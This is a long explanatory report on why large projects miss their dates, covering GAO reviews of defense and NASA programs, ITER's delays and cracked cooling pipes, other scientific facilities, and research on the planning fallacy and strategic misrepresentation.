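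A satellite program can also keep a launch date by leaving less time to learn from earlier satellites. The Space Development Agency, part of the US Space Force, is building missile-tracking satellites in successive batches so that each can benefit from experience with the previous one. The first batch was due to launch no earlier than May 2026, 13 months later than planned, but the agency kept the second batch's launch start date of between April and June 2027. It expects the first demonstration in orbit in January 2027, less than six months before the second batch starts launching and 13 months after it awarded agreements for the third. The second batch may well launch on time, but its builders will have little chance to apply lessons from the first.

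When GAO reviewed NASA's lunar lander project in 2026, the demonstrations of propellant transfer and of an uncrewed mission were already more than a year late, but the project's baseline was still February 2028. The baseline for the upgraded Moon rocket had not changed either, and that project had only one month of schedule reserve left when NASA stopped work on it.

Schedule reserve is time that planners set aside for problems, and using some of it isn't a failure. A late test is therefore weaker evidence than a missed final date, and the two kinds of delay shouldn't be added together. The important measure is how much reserve remains relative to the work left. One month of reserve is very little for a rocket that was not due to be ready until January 2028.

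### Technology readiness

Some of the delayed programs told GAO that immature technology was a cause. Engineers rate maturity using technology readiness levels from 1 to 9. The wording here condenses the definitions in the 2026 weapons review.

| Level | What the developers have shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | Scientists have observed the basic principles |
| 2 | Someone has proposed a practical use, without detailed proof |
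| 3 | Analysis and laboratory experiments support the critical function |
| 4 | Basic components work together in a laboratory |
| 5 | Components work together in a realistic simulated environment |
| 6 | A representative prototype works in a relevant environment, such as a high-fidelity laboratory |
| 7 | A prototype works in an operational environment, such as an aircraft, a vehicle or space |
| 8 | The finished system passes its tests |
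| 9 | The finished system works in real missions |

The levels are in order but not equally far apart. Moving from level 3 to level 4 may take a few months for one technology and many years for another, so a readiness level can't be converted directly into a date. It does indicate which kinds of failure the developers have had a chance to discover. A component at level 4 has worked on a laboratory bench, but nobody has yet exposed it to the vibration, heat or interference it will meet in a vehicle.

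The Government Accountability Office (GAO) considers a technology mature enough for product development at technology readiness level 7. For satellites it accepts level 6, because testing a prototype in space is difficult.

The best evidence on starting too early comes from the Defense Department's middle tier of acquisition, a shortcut for programs that are supposed to produce a working prototype or finish fielding a system within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programs GAO examined entered this pathway with technologies at technology readiness level 6 or lower, some of them at level 3 or 4. Of eight such programs still on the pathway in 2026, seven still had immature technologies.

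The true share of programs with immature technology at the start may be higher than 18 in 40, because GAO also found 11 programs that began on the pathway without identifying which technologies were critical. For one of them, the XM30 armored infantry vehicle, the Army identified the critical technologies seven years after putting the program on the pathway, and then found that several were immature.

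The pathway's name and five-year limit are poor guides to when troops will get a usable weapon. Of the 16 rapid prototyping efforts that GAO reviewed in both 2022 and 2023, six had postponed their operational demonstrations by at least a year. The program to replace the B-52 bomber's engines began on the rapid pathway and then moved to the ordinary one. Under the current plan, it will provide an initial capability 14 years after it started, which is longer than the average for programs that used no accelerated pathway.

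The five-year clock can start well after a program enters the rapid pathway. The Army put the XM30 on the pathway in 2018, but the Defense Department counts from 2021, when the Army first committed funds. The Navy finished its rapid-pathway work on an air-launched hypersonic anti-ship missile ahead of schedule, but it delivered no capability and cancelled the program. That effort would still count as a success if the measure were whether efforts met their planned end dates.

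GAO contrasts these cases with the F-15EX fighter, whose critical technologies were at level 7 or higher when it entered the pathway. It reached full-rate production within five years. The comparison supports GAO's argument but doesn't isolate the effect of technological maturity. The F-15EX is a new version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972, so its designers faced fewer unknowns of every kind, including how to fit the parts together and manufacture them. Programs that begin at level 4 are usually more ambitious and might run late even if every component had been ready.

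Starting early is also defensible, because building a prototype is a way to find out whether a technology works, and Defense Department policy allows programs to use the pathway to mature a capability faster. GAO acknowledges that these programs have no good alternative route for maturing their technologies. It recommended that the department either require mature technologies at the start or develop immature ones separately, and the department agreed. For someone judging an announced date, the problem is the promise of a working product within five years while basic parts of it are still unproven.

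NASA is stricter about finishing technology development before setting a project's baseline. The project team is supposed to complete that development by the preliminary design review, and NASA normally sets the baseline after the review. In GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2024), nine of the 11 projects that reported critical technologies had brought them to technology readiness level 6 by that review.

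This should make NASA's dates more reliable, but readiness doesn't protect a project from problems elsewhere. The last three months of delay to the NISAR radar satellite came after a launch failure on a separate Indian mission. Investigators had to make sure the same fault would not affect NISAR's rocket.

### What NASA's total delay consists of

Four projects account for 13.7 of the 14 years of total delay that GAO reports across 18 NASA projects. The Solar Electric Propulsion thrusters are 4.1 years behind their original baseline, an experimental quiet supersonic aircraft was 3.8 years late, Orion 3.0 and NISAR 2.8. The Roman space telescope adds 0.6 years, and a probe to study the boundary of the solar system subtracts 0.3 because it launched early. The other 12 projects have no delay, so the median is zero.

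It would be a mistake to conclude from this median that a typical NASA project finishes on time. None of the 12 has finished. Sorting them by their status in the 2026 review shows how little their zeros reveal:

| Status | Projects with zero delay |
|---|---|
| First year with a baseline | 2: support for a European Mars rover, and a vehicle to bring down the International Space Station |
| Cancelled or discontinued | 2: the hybrid-electric aircraft and the upgraded Moon rocket |
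| Paused, with their future undecided | 2: the Gateway station in lunar orbit and a mobile launch tower |
| Continuing, with the schedule under review | 1: the lunar lander |
| Continuing, with due dates from November 2027 to July 2029 | 5: two space telescopes, a solar observatory, a pair of gravity-mapping satellites and a probe to Saturn's moon Titan |

NASA completed the baselines for the two newest projects in April 2026, so their zeros show only that it had not revised those baselines within a few months.

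The paused and discontinued projects do more to make the record look better than it is, because several were in trouble when NASA stopped them. Gateway had a corrosion problem that threatened its launch date, and the contractor for the launch tower was behind schedule. If NASA had continued these projects, some would probably have reported delays within a year or two. Instead, their last recorded delay is zero, even though the people counting on them may never get them.

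The only evidence of punctuality comes from the five continuing projects in the last row, and it is weak because all of their due dates were more than a year away. The four finished projects had a median delay of 2.9 years. One was early, and the other three were at least 2.8 years late.

These delays would be longer if measured against the dates that project managers work to. The manager of a major NASA project works to a management agreement that contains some reserve. NASA also makes an agency-level commitment with a later date, which can include additional reserve held by headquarters. GAO measures lateness against this later date, so a project can miss its manager's date, use the headquarters reserve and still count as on time.

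Schedules revised after a delay have also slipped. In January 2024 NASA rebaselined the supersonic aircraft and set its first flight for October of that year. It flew in October 2025, so a nine-month plan took 21 months, a slip factor of 2.3. For NISAR, NASA allowed 26 months in its 2022 rebaseline and took 35, a factor of 1.35. The supersonic aircraft shows that even a date only a few months away can slip substantially.

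The thruster project will probably slip again. Its baseline depends on a life test that takes three and a half years and can't be sped up to make up for a late start. Project officials expected to miss the current date of January 2029, but hoped to recover some time because NASA now plans to use the thrusters on a different spacecraft, where they would run for fewer hours.

### Changes in the portfolio

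The total delay across NASA's project portfolio fell from 20.9 years in 2023 to 14.5 in 2024. GAO attributes the fall mainly to the departure of two projects, the original version of the Moon rocket and its ground systems, which were each four years late and left after demonstrating their initial capability. Excluding those two projects, the total rose by about 1.6 years, from 12.9 to 14.5.

Between 2025 and 2026, by contrast, the total delay rose from 13.1 years to 14.0, even though the projects on the 2026 list improved their combined schedule by one month. Two projects that were a combined 12 months ahead of schedule had left the portfolio, so their lead no longer offset delays in other projects.

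GAO expects another large change in the next review, when Orion, NISAR and the supersonic aircraft leave the list. The probe that launched early has also finished development and should leave with them. If nothing else changes, the total delay will then fall from 14 years to about 4.7 without any remaining project getting faster. The thrusters account for 4.1 of those 4.7 years.

For this reason, GAO distinguishes between changes in the total delay caused by the projects themselves and changes caused by projects joining or leaving the list. Without that distinction, the total can't show whether NASA has become better or worse at keeping to schedules. The total is even less suitable for forecasting a new project's delay, because it depends on how many projects are on the list and how recently they began.

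### The longest delays

In 2025 GAO examined the costs of 53 major NASA projects that had completed development or entered its final phase since 2009. Thirty stayed below a 15% overrun in development cost, the threshold at which NASA must notify Congress. Three of the 53, all connected with the Artemis program of Moon missions, accounted for nearly $7 billion in overruns, almost half of the total.

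This analysis covers cost only, and delays appear to be spread more evenly. In the 2026 portfolio, Orion accounts for 73% of the total cost overrun but only 21% of the total delay. The thrusters have the longest delay but account for just over 1% of the cost overrun. In Flyvbjerg and Budzier's dam data, cost overruns also have a fatter tail than schedule overruns. One likely reason is that a project with a large workforce spends heavily in every month of delay, while a small project can wait a long time at little expense.

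Some delays are still extreme, and the James Webb Space Telescope's was one of the longest in NASA's recent history. NASA's 2009 baseline set the launch for June 2014. The telescope launched in December 2021, seven and a half years late, with a slip factor of about 2.5. NASA had revised the baseline date to October 2018 and later to March 2021, and the launch was only nine months late measured against the March 2021 date.

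Webb's delay was longer than the combined delay of any two projects in the 2026 portfolio, except the thrusters and the supersonic aircraft. Adding another project with Webb's delay would raise the portfolio's total delay from 14 years to 21.5 but leave the median at zero.

GAO's 2026 portfolio totals also exclude NASA's Commercial Crew Program, which pays Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, because the program never set a formal baseline. GAO does list the original milestone dates, which were April 2017 for SpaceX and August 2017 for Boeing. SpaceX reached its milestone in November 2020, 3.6 years late. Boeing's current date is fall 2026, about nine years late, which is a longer delay than Webb's. Including both companies would nearly double the portfolio's total delay.

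NASA awarded both contracts in September 2014. Counted from then, SpaceX's slip factor was about 2.4, and Boeing's will be about 4 even if it meets its current date. The projects had the same customer, destination and starting date, and their planned durations differed by only four months. Even so, a forecast that Boeing would be as late as SpaceX would have predicted less than half of Boeing's delay.

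Launch dates can also make a failed project look complete, because a project usually counts as finished when it launches. GAO lists 52 NASA projects whose development ended between 2007 and 2026. NASA cancelled three of them, and two others, the Orbiting Carbon Observatory and a climate satellite called Glory, launched but never reached orbit. Scientists who needed the carbon observatory's measurements had to wait for its replacement, which launched in 2014, five years after the original.

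## ITER and other large scientific facilities

Unlike a spacecraft project, which usually ends at launch, a project to build a research machine on the ground has no obvious end point. Its builders can switch on a partial machine years before the full experiment can run, so the measured delay depends heavily on which of those events they promised. ITER, a fusion experiment under construction at Cadarache in southern France, is an extreme case.

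China, Europe, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building ITER together. It is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields confine a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons separate from nuclei. Hydrogen nuclei in the plasma fuse and release energy. The main goal is to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a gain of ten, in pulses of 400 seconds. That requires fusing deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Tritium is radioactive, and fusing it makes the machine radioactive too, so the researchers will start with ordinary hydrogen and deuterium and add tritium last.

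### Successive dates

When the members signed the ITER agreement in 2006, they expected first plasma in 2016. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* shows the date moving to 2019, then 2020, then 2025. In 2024 management replaced first plasma with a different milestone, the start of research operation, scheduled for 2034.

Accounts differ on when ITER's target date moved to 2019 and what the original date was. Physics World dates the move to 2011. World Nuclear News' *New schedule agreed for Iter fusion project* reports that the ITER Council, the project's governing body, agreed on November 2019 in July 2010, and gives 2018 as the original date. A European Commission paper also dates the first rebaselining to 2010, so that year is probably right. The 2018 date looks like an intermediate target between 2016 and 2019.

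In whole calendar years, with current forecasts standing in for actual dates, the schedules compare as follows:

| Milestone | Plan dates from | Planned | Current forecast | Slip | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plasma, then start of research operation | 2006 | 2016 | 2034 | 18 years | 2.8 |
| First plasma, then start of research operation | 2016 | 2025 | 2034 | 9 years | 2.0 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2016 | 2033 | 2036 | 3 years | 1.2 |
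| Deuterium-tritium operation | 2010 | 2027 | 2039 | 12 years | 1.7 |
| Deuterium-tritium operation | 2016 | 2035 | 2039 | 4 years | 1.2 |

If the original date for first plasma was 2018, the factor of 2.8 falls to 2.3. All five factors could still rise, because the events are years away.

The factors of 2.8 and 2.0 compare different events. Under the 2016 baseline, first plasma meant a brief hydrogen test at 100 kiloamperes, less than 1% of the machine's full current. The machine would have lacked its divertor, which absorbs heat from the plasma, and the blocks that shield the vessel wall. Four stages of further assembly and operation would have followed. Under the 2024 baseline, those parts go in before first plasma, and 27 months of research follow. ITER (2024), in a summary for journalists, said the old test had relatively little scientific value. In ITER's *New baseline to prioritize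 robust start to exploitation*, Pietro Barabaschi, the Director-General since 2022, called it "symbolic".

That description is technically fair, but it came after the original date could no longer be met. In 2016 the Council had announced a schedule "focused on First Plasma" (ITER, 2016), which it set for December 2025. Anyone who planned around that announcement was waiting for an event that will now never happen in that form, so strictly speaking the event has no slip factor.

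ITER maintains that the 2016 and 2024 baselines aren't directly comparable, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline*. This is true of first plasma but much less so of the later milestones. Deuterium-tritium operation means running the machine on its real fuel in both plans, and it is scheduled four years later in the 2024 plan.

The factor of 1.2 for that milestone is measured from the 2016 baseline, which had already moved deuterium-tritium operation from March 2027 to 2035. It is about the same as the factor for roads and bridges in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's figures. Measured from the 2010 schedule, the factor is 1.7, close to the average for nuclear power plants. Counting only from 2016 leaves out eight of the twelve years of slip.

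### Why the 2025 date failed

In its summary for journalists, ITER attributed the delay to the pandemic, components that were harder to make than expected, quality problems in design and manufacturing, and overly optimistic planning. ITER said it had been publicly clear since October 2020 that first plasma could not be achieved in 2025. Its engineers did not find the best-known defects, the cracked cooling pipes, until late 2021, so the cracks lengthened a delay that was already expected.

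The pandemic partly explains the delay. It closed some suppliers' factories, held up shipping and made inspections difficult. But by October 2020 it had lasted less than a year, and more than five years remained before the deadline, so a plan with ample reserve might still have met it.

Barabaschi has said that the 2025 date was unrealistic from the start, even before the defects appeared. He told a fusion conference in 2023 that there had been "no way even three years ago" to meet it, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER director general promises 'realistic' project timeline*. A new head has an interest in blaming the plan he inherited, but the organization also conceded that parts of the manufacturing and assembly plan had been too optimistic, which makes his view easier to believe.

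The 2006 plan had a similar weakness, because its 2016 date was for a machine whose design was not yet settled. The members had signed the agreement on the basis of a 2001 design, which they had adopted partly so that they could divide up the work. Holtkamp (2009), then one of ITER's senior managers, reported in slides that a later review found about 80 design changes necessary, although only a few had a major impact.

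The official date also stayed in place after the project's own managers had stopped expecting to meet it. It remained in the approved schedule for almost four years, from October 2020 until a new baseline was presented in mid-2024.

### Cracked pipes and distorted joints

ITER's ring-shaped chamber consists of nine modules, each covering 40 degrees. Each module contains a sector of the steel vacuum vessel, two of the superconducting magnets that confine the plasma, and a thermal shield between the vessel and the magnets. The shield protects the magnets, which operate at 4 kelvin (−269 °C), from the warmer vessel. Coolant flows through pipes welded to the shield's panels.

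Those pipes leaked during tests in late 2021. ITER's *Key components to be repaired* traces the leaks to the hydrochloric acid that the manufacturer used to clean the panels before silver plating. The acid left chlorine residues in tiny pockets near the welds. Bending and welding had also left the pipes under stress, and together the stress and the chlorine slowly opened cracks up to 2.2 mm deep, enough to go through the pipe wall.

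All the leaks were in about 1 km of piping around some of the vessel's ports. Another 23 km had not leaked, so the engineers at first suspected a local problem. In September 2022 they found cracks in those pipes too, according to Noh, Rodilla Hoyo and colleagues in *Recovery of ITER Sector Modules from Critical Issues*. Most of the cracks were less than 0.3 mm deep and might never have leaked. But nobody could reach a shield between the vessel and the magnets to repair it once the machine was finished, so management decided to replace all the pipes.

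Manufacturers weld each vessel sector from four segments, and welding distorts steel. On the first three sectors to arrive, the edges were further out of position than the specification allowed. The automated machines that were supposed to weld those edges to the neighboring sectors need tight tolerances. ITER's *Vacuum vessel repair* reports that all nine sectors had edges out of position to some degree.

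ITER lowered its first module into the assembly pit in May 2022, after 18 months of work. Engineers considered correcting the edges of the module's sector in the pit, but the module also had cracked pipes, and replacing them meant taking it apart. ITER lifted the module out 14 months after installing it.

Noh and colleagues estimate that removing and dismantling the module caused a delay of about three years. This is consistent with the installation record, which shows that the next module went into the pit in April 2025, 35 months after the first.

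Welders added metal to the vessel sectors where the edges fell short, and technicians then cut the edges to shape with portable milling machines developed for the job. The contractor repairing the shields removed the old pipes, milled 2 mm off the panels where the pipes had been attached, and welded on new ones made of a more corrosion-resistant steel. At the same time, ITER had some shield segments remade from scratch in case the repair failed.

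During the repair, some panels sat in damp air at a port after a customs inspection and began to corrode, partly because their silver coating was thinner than specified. The engineers decided to strip off the silver and polish the steel instead, which let slightly more heat through.

The defects only partly explain the three-year slip in full magnetic energy, even though the repairs also come to three years. The project had already lost time before anyone found the defects, and the new plan recovered some of the delay by combining assembly stages that would have followed first plasma. The slip is therefore a net figure that understates the total time lost.

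### The regulator and the division of parts

France's nuclear safety regulator, then called ASN, required ITER to get its approval before welding the first two vessel sectors together. Perrier (2022), in *The next step in ITER licensing*, explains that this was because the weld is effectively irreversible. To get approval, ITER had to show that the concrete slab under the building was strong enough as built and that its calculations of radiation levels around the machine were sound.

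ITER applied for approval in March 2020. ASN's report for 2021 found that the design of the vessel and its equipment was not far enough advanced, and in January 2022 ASN declined to lift the restriction. In its report for 2022, ASN asked for a new file covering the structure, radiation exposure and the distorted sectors.

Physics World describes the regulator's restriction as a brief halt to assembly, which overstates it. The restriction covered welding, and ITER installed its first module four months after the regulator's letter. Perrier, who headed ITER's safety department, wrote in February 2022 that the decision had not affected the schedule so far. Seven months later, the defects stopped module assembly. The restriction might well have caused a delay even without the defects, but the two delays would have overlapped, so adding them together would exaggerate the effect.

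More recently the regulator has helped by agreeing to exempt the vacuum vessel from French rules on pressure equipment. The ITER Council expects this to save time and money, according to a report on its June 2026 meeting (ITER, 2026).

The members' division of work is harder to assess as a cause of delay. They contribute mostly components instead of cash. For one of the later modules, Korea supplied the vessel sector and the shield panels, while Europe and Japan supplied the pair of magnets, according to ITER's *A “record performance” brings assembly back on track*. Engineers can't finish a module until all its parts arrive, so any one supplier can delay it. Europe took 16 years to make its five vessel sectors, and the last reached the site on 2 October 2026, according to OKdiario's *Europa tardó 16 años en fabricar su parte de la cámara* (2026).

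The Korean and European manufacturers used the same welding techniques for all nine sectors of the vessel, and all nine came out with distorted edges. A single manufacturer using those techniques would probably have had the same trouble, so splitting the work did not by itself cause the distortion. ITER's 2024 list of causes does not mention the division of parts among countries, although managers who answer to those countries would have reason to be tactful.

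### A good start against the new baseline

Assembly has gone well since the repairs. In July 2026 ITER installed the sixth of the nine modules, almost six months ahead of the 2024 baseline. ITER (2026) announced that it expected to install the last one in mid-2027 instead of December 2027. The crew installed the seventh on 25 and 26 November. It was the first they had to lower between two modules already in place, with less than 5 cm of clearance on each side at the tightest points. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that the assembly manager expects the last two by early spring 2027.

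The crew has become faster. The first module took 18 months to assemble. The seventh took about 5.3 months from the start of assembly to installation, the shortest time yet, according to the Chinese technology news report *全球最大“人造太阳”第 7 个真空室模块吊装就位，安装进度超四分之三* from IT之家. Repetition makes the forecast for the last two modules fairly credible, even though they have irregular shapes, unlike the first seven.

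Part of ITER's lead over the official plan probably comes from slack in the baseline. When his team finished the first repaired module in 2025, ITER's head of construction, Sergio Orlandi, promised one installation "every two to three months", according to ITER's *Sector module #7 finalized*. The seven lifts between April 2025 and November 2026 came a little more than three months apart on average, slightly slower than Orlandi's goal but still well ahead of the official plan. Including slack in a baseline is sensible, and the opposite of what happened in 2016.

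ITER's managers also cite the schedule performance index, which divides the value of the work completed by the value of the work planned by the same date, both at budgeted prices. In *ITER*, a set of slides for a symposium in Tokyo, Barabaschi (2026) gives the index as 1.03 since the new baseline. If work was spread evenly over 2024 and 2025, a 3% lead amounts to about three weeks.

The index is weak evidence about the finish date. It counts a euro's worth of early work on a storage building as much as a euro's worth on the task that everything else depends on. It also returns to 1.0 at the end of any project, however late, because all the planned work is then done. The six-month lead on the modules is much better evidence, since module assembly is on the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines when the project can finish.

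Six months is about 5% of the decade between the 2024 baseline and the start of research. Most of the difficult steps are still ahead. Workers must weld the nine sectors into a sealed vessel, install the divertor and shield blocks, and cool and test all the systems together. Nobody has done any of this on a machine this size, so the crew's experience with lifting modules will help only a little.

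ITER has also made good starts before. The 2016 announcement of the December 2025 date said that every milestone so far had been completed "on or ahead of schedule". In November 2017 the Council concluded that the project was still on track, according to *ITER Update* (2017). In May 2022 ITER lowered the first module into the pit, which looked like a major step forward, but the module later had to be removed.

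Early success should raise confidence in the 2034 date only modestly, because it also happens under plans that later fail. The present record deserves somewhat more weight than the earlier one, because ITER has repaired known defects and repeated the same critical task seven times. The present record is good evidence that module assembly will finish in 2027, but weak evidence about 2034 and weaker still about 2039.

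### Accelerators, telescopes and other facilities

ITER is unusual in its size, politics and novel parts, so it isn't representative of scientific facilities in general. The closest comparison is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Like ITER, the LHC was a one-off international machine that depended on superconducting magnets, and it needed thousands of them.

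In December 1994, CERN's council approved building the Large Hadron Collider in two stages, with a reduced-energy version in 2004 and the full machine in 2008. Two years later it chose to build the full machine in one stage, by 2005. The first beam circulated in September 2008. Nine days later, a faulty electrical connection between two magnets released a large amount of helium and damaged dozens of magnets, and the repairs took more than a year. High-energy collisions for research began in March 2010.

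Measured from the 1996 plan, the LHC's slip factor is about 1.3 for the first beam and 1.6 for the start of high-energy research. The first beam showed that the machine worked at all, roughly as first plasma would have done for ITER, but a serious fault followed. ITER's managers can reasonably argue that testing more of their machine before starting it will avoid a similar fault.

The Superconducting Super Collider was a planned particle accelerator in Texas, with a tunnel 87 km around. President Reagan approved it in 1987 for completion in 1996. By the early 1990s the official date had moved to 1999 and the estimated cost had more than doubled. The Clinton administration proposed stretching construction into the 2000s, but Congress cancelled the project in October 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion. Its forecast slip factor at cancellation, based on the 1999 date, was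 only about 1.3. Averages of finished projects exclude it, as they do the cancelled weapon programs.

Smaller American facilities have a better record. GAO also reviews the National Science Foundation's large construction projects, including two telescopes that are now complete. The Rubin Observatory in Chile, which the Department of Energy helped fund, started construction in August 2014 and was due in October 2022. It released its first images in June 2025. The Inouye Solar Telescope in Hawaii was due in June 2020, a date already revised after a dispute over the site, and was finished in November 2021. The pandemic interrupted work on both.

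In 2008, GAO found that the Department of Energy's Office of Science, which builds the department's research machines, had kept most of its projects within budget and on schedule. Two later projects fit that description reasonably well. LCLS-II, an upgrade to an X-ray laser in California, was due in June 2022 and produced its first X-rays in September 2023. The Facility for Rare Isotope Beams in Michigan finished in January 2022, five months early.

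| Facility and event | Plan dates from | Planned | Actual | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHC, first beam | 1996 | 2005 | 2008 | 1.3 |
| LHC, high-energy research | 1996 | 2005 | 2010 | 1.6 |
| Superconducting Super Collider | 1987 | 1996 | Cancelled in 1993 | None |
| Rubin Observatory, first images | August 2014 | October 2022 | June 2025 | 1.3 |
| Inouye Solar Telescope | 2013 (rebaseline) | June 2020 | November 2021 | 1.2 |
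| LCLS-II, first X-rays | March 2016 | June 2022 | September 2023 | 1.2 |
| Facility for Rare Isotope Beams | August 2013 | June 2022 | January 2022 | 0.95 |

The Department of Energy's good results are partly due to setting baselines after much of the design work is done. When the department chose Michigan State University as the site for the isotope facility in December 2008, it expected design and construction to take about a decade, but they took 13 years. Measured from that announcement, the facility was roughly three years late, with a slip factor of about 1.3, although it finished early against its later baseline, with a slip factor of 0.95.

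Six facilities are far too few for a reference class, and they are well-known cases rather than a random sample. They still suggest that ITER's factor of 1.7 for deuterium-tritium operation, measured from 2010, is high for a scientific facility, while the 1.2 measured from 2016 is ordinary. A new facility that uses familiar technology and sets its baseline late will probably keep closer to its schedule than ITER or the LHC.

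Finishing a facility also doesn't guarantee the performance that justified it. The LHC's design energy is 14 teraelectronvolts, and the highest it has reached is 13.6. The National Ignition Facility, a laser fusion laboratory in California, achieved ignition many years after its construction was finished. ITER's 2039 date is for the start of deuterium-tritium operation, after which researchers will still have to achieve the gain of ten.

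## Theories and experiments on why schedules slip

Most dams, railways and nuclear plants finish late. Managers usually explain a late project by the events that delayed it, which at ITER included cracked pipes, distorted steel and a pandemic. Such events account for an individual delay but don't explain why delays are so common.

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for dates that are too early. They differ in what they assume the planner believes, and each implies a different correction.

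| Explanation | Does the planner believe the date? | What should reduce the slip |
|---|---|---|
| Planning fallacy | Yes | Estimating from similar past projects |
| Strategic misrepresentation | No | Rewarding accurate dates and penalizing false ones |
| Selection | Yes, and the dates are right on average across all proposals | Adding time to the proposals that win approval |
| Structure of the work | Yes, and the date for each task may be reasonable | Calculating a finish date for all the tasks together |

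More than one of these can be true of the same project.

### The planning fallacy

People commit the planning fallacy when they predict that their own task will go better than similar past tasks did, even though they know how those tasks went. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky named it in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Defense Department that became a journal article in 1979. They argued that forecasters rely on the details of the current project and neglect the record of similar ones, even when they have it. Adding a margin for delay seldom helps enough, because the new estimate stays too close to the old one. Kahneman and Tversky also wrote that people often underestimate even when a low estimate harms them, but they cited no study of this.

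Kahneman had seen this in his own work. In 1976 he was leading a team writing a high-school course on judgment and decision making for Israel's education ministry. After about a year, he asked the members to write down how much longer a complete draft would take, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how long similar teams had needed from the same point. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average.

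The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, a slip factor of about 4 against the two-year estimate. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, attributed such forecasts to an "inside view" that treats each problem as unique. Fox knew the record but had not thought to use it, and his own written estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's.

One project is weak evidence, and in *Beware the 'inside view'* Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's forecast a fluke. His account of why the team's own forecast failed is more useful. The members had extrapolated from two finished chapters, which were easier than the later ones and were written when enthusiasm was highest. They also could have expected some kind of trouble, even though they could not have foreseen the particular divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems that followed.

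Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested the idea on 37 Canadian psychology students close to finishing their honors theses. Each student gave a best guess of the submission date, a date if everything went as well as possible, and a date if everything went as badly as possible.

| Forecast | Average prediction | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
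| Best guess | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as badly as possible | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The students actually took 55.5 days on average, a slip factor of 1.64. That average excludes four students who still had not submitted two semesters later. Even the worst-case dates were a week too early on average, although in a sample this small that difference could be due to chance.

The best guesses were still informative, because students who expected to take longer generally did (a correlation of 0.77). Asking for a worst case removed most of the average bias but made individual forecasts no more accurate. The worst-case forecasts missed by 23.2 days on average, compared with 22.6 for the best guesses, because some students now allowed far too much time while others still allowed too little.

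To test whether students gave early dates just to impress the interviewer, Buehler and his co-authors ran a further study. They asked 104 undergraduates to predict when they would finish two tasks planned for the coming week, and told some of them that the researchers would check their accuracy. The warning made no difference. School tasks took 10.7 days instead of the predicted 5.8, and other tasks, such as fixing a bicycle, took 9.2 instead of 5.0. The students were 74% certain of their dates for school tasks, but only 37% finished on time. Unlike in the thesis study, the students reported these completion dates themselves, but they had little obvious reason to exaggerate their lateness.

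The researchers recorded 78 students thinking aloud while they made predictions. About 71% of the students' thoughts were plans for doing the work, 7% were about past experience and 3% were about problems that might arise. This fits the theory, but students who mentioned the past were no more likely to finish on time. An experiment gives better evidence that neglecting the past causes the error. When Buehler and colleagues told students to connect their past experiences with their predictions, the bias disappeared.

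The research also suggests why people don't learn from being late. The students blamed earlier delays on outside, temporary and specific causes, such as a broken computer, which gave them no reason to expect another delay. People who predicted when someone else would finish made more use of the past, but the dates they predicted were too late.

*From Origami to Software Development* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2012), a review of research on predicted working time, found that people often overestimate short tasks, so the planning fallacy is not a general tendency to underestimate time. One simple explanation is that people who are unsure about a task guess something close to a familiar duration, which is too long for a short task and too short for a long one. If so, underestimates should be most common in large projects.

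Working time also differs from completion time. A student may correctly estimate that an essay needs ten hours and still finish a week late because other work came first. The Canadian experiments measured completion dates, which are more useful to someone waiting for a project.

Unlike a student's thesis, a nuclear plant has professional planners and formal reviews. Still, Kahneman and Tversky cited earlier research in which engineers underestimated how long power station repairs would take, and *Backward planning*, a later paper on predicting completion times, lists studies that found the same bias in personal, academic and work tasks. The student experiments show that people can predict too early a finish without any large reward for doing so, but they can't show how much of a megaproject's delay has the same cause.

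### Strategic misrepresentation

Strategic misrepresentation is the deliberate understatement of time or cost to win approval or funding. The best-known argument that it occurs is in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002), which studied costs rather than schedules. In its sample of 258 transport projects, 86% cost more than estimated, and the average overrun was 28%.

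Flyvbjerg and his co-authors argued, largely by elimination, that lying best explained the errors in cost forecasts. They reasoned that honest errors should fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink as forecasters learn from past projects, but the actual errors were lopsided and had not shrunk over time.

Neither step is convincing. Honest errors can also be lopsided, and the planning fallacy predicts a lack of learning, since people treat each past delay as an exception. Forecasts do sometimes improve, as Chapman's figures for English roads show.

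The argument from incentives is better. American states receive most of their highway money by formula, so a road department gains little from a low estimate and needs accurate ones to plan its budget. Voters more often decide on large railways, bridges and tunnels, so the promoters of these projects have a reason to make them look cheap. The average cost overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels and 20% for roads, the order one would expect from these incentives. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors presented this explanation as speculation that needed more research.

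The schedule figures fit less well with the idea that the need to win votes produces early dates. If it did, bridges and tunnels should have overrun their schedules by clearly more than roads. In Flyvbjerg and Budzier's later data, railways overran by far more than roads, but bridges and tunnels overran by hardly more. Promoters may care less about understating time than cost, or rail may be late for other reasons.

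Promoters can also mislead by omission. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe "salami tactics", in which promoters leave out parts of a project, such as safety or environmental work, and add them one at a time after approval. A schedule that omits two years of permitting could still be accurate for everything it includes.

Many people gain when a megaproject starts. Flyvbjerg's article for the Cato Institute lists politicians who want visible monuments, engineers who want to build the tallest or longest structure, and businesses and unions that want the contracts and jobs. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, argued in a newspaper column about an over-budget bus and rail terminal that nothing would get built if people knew the real cost in advance.

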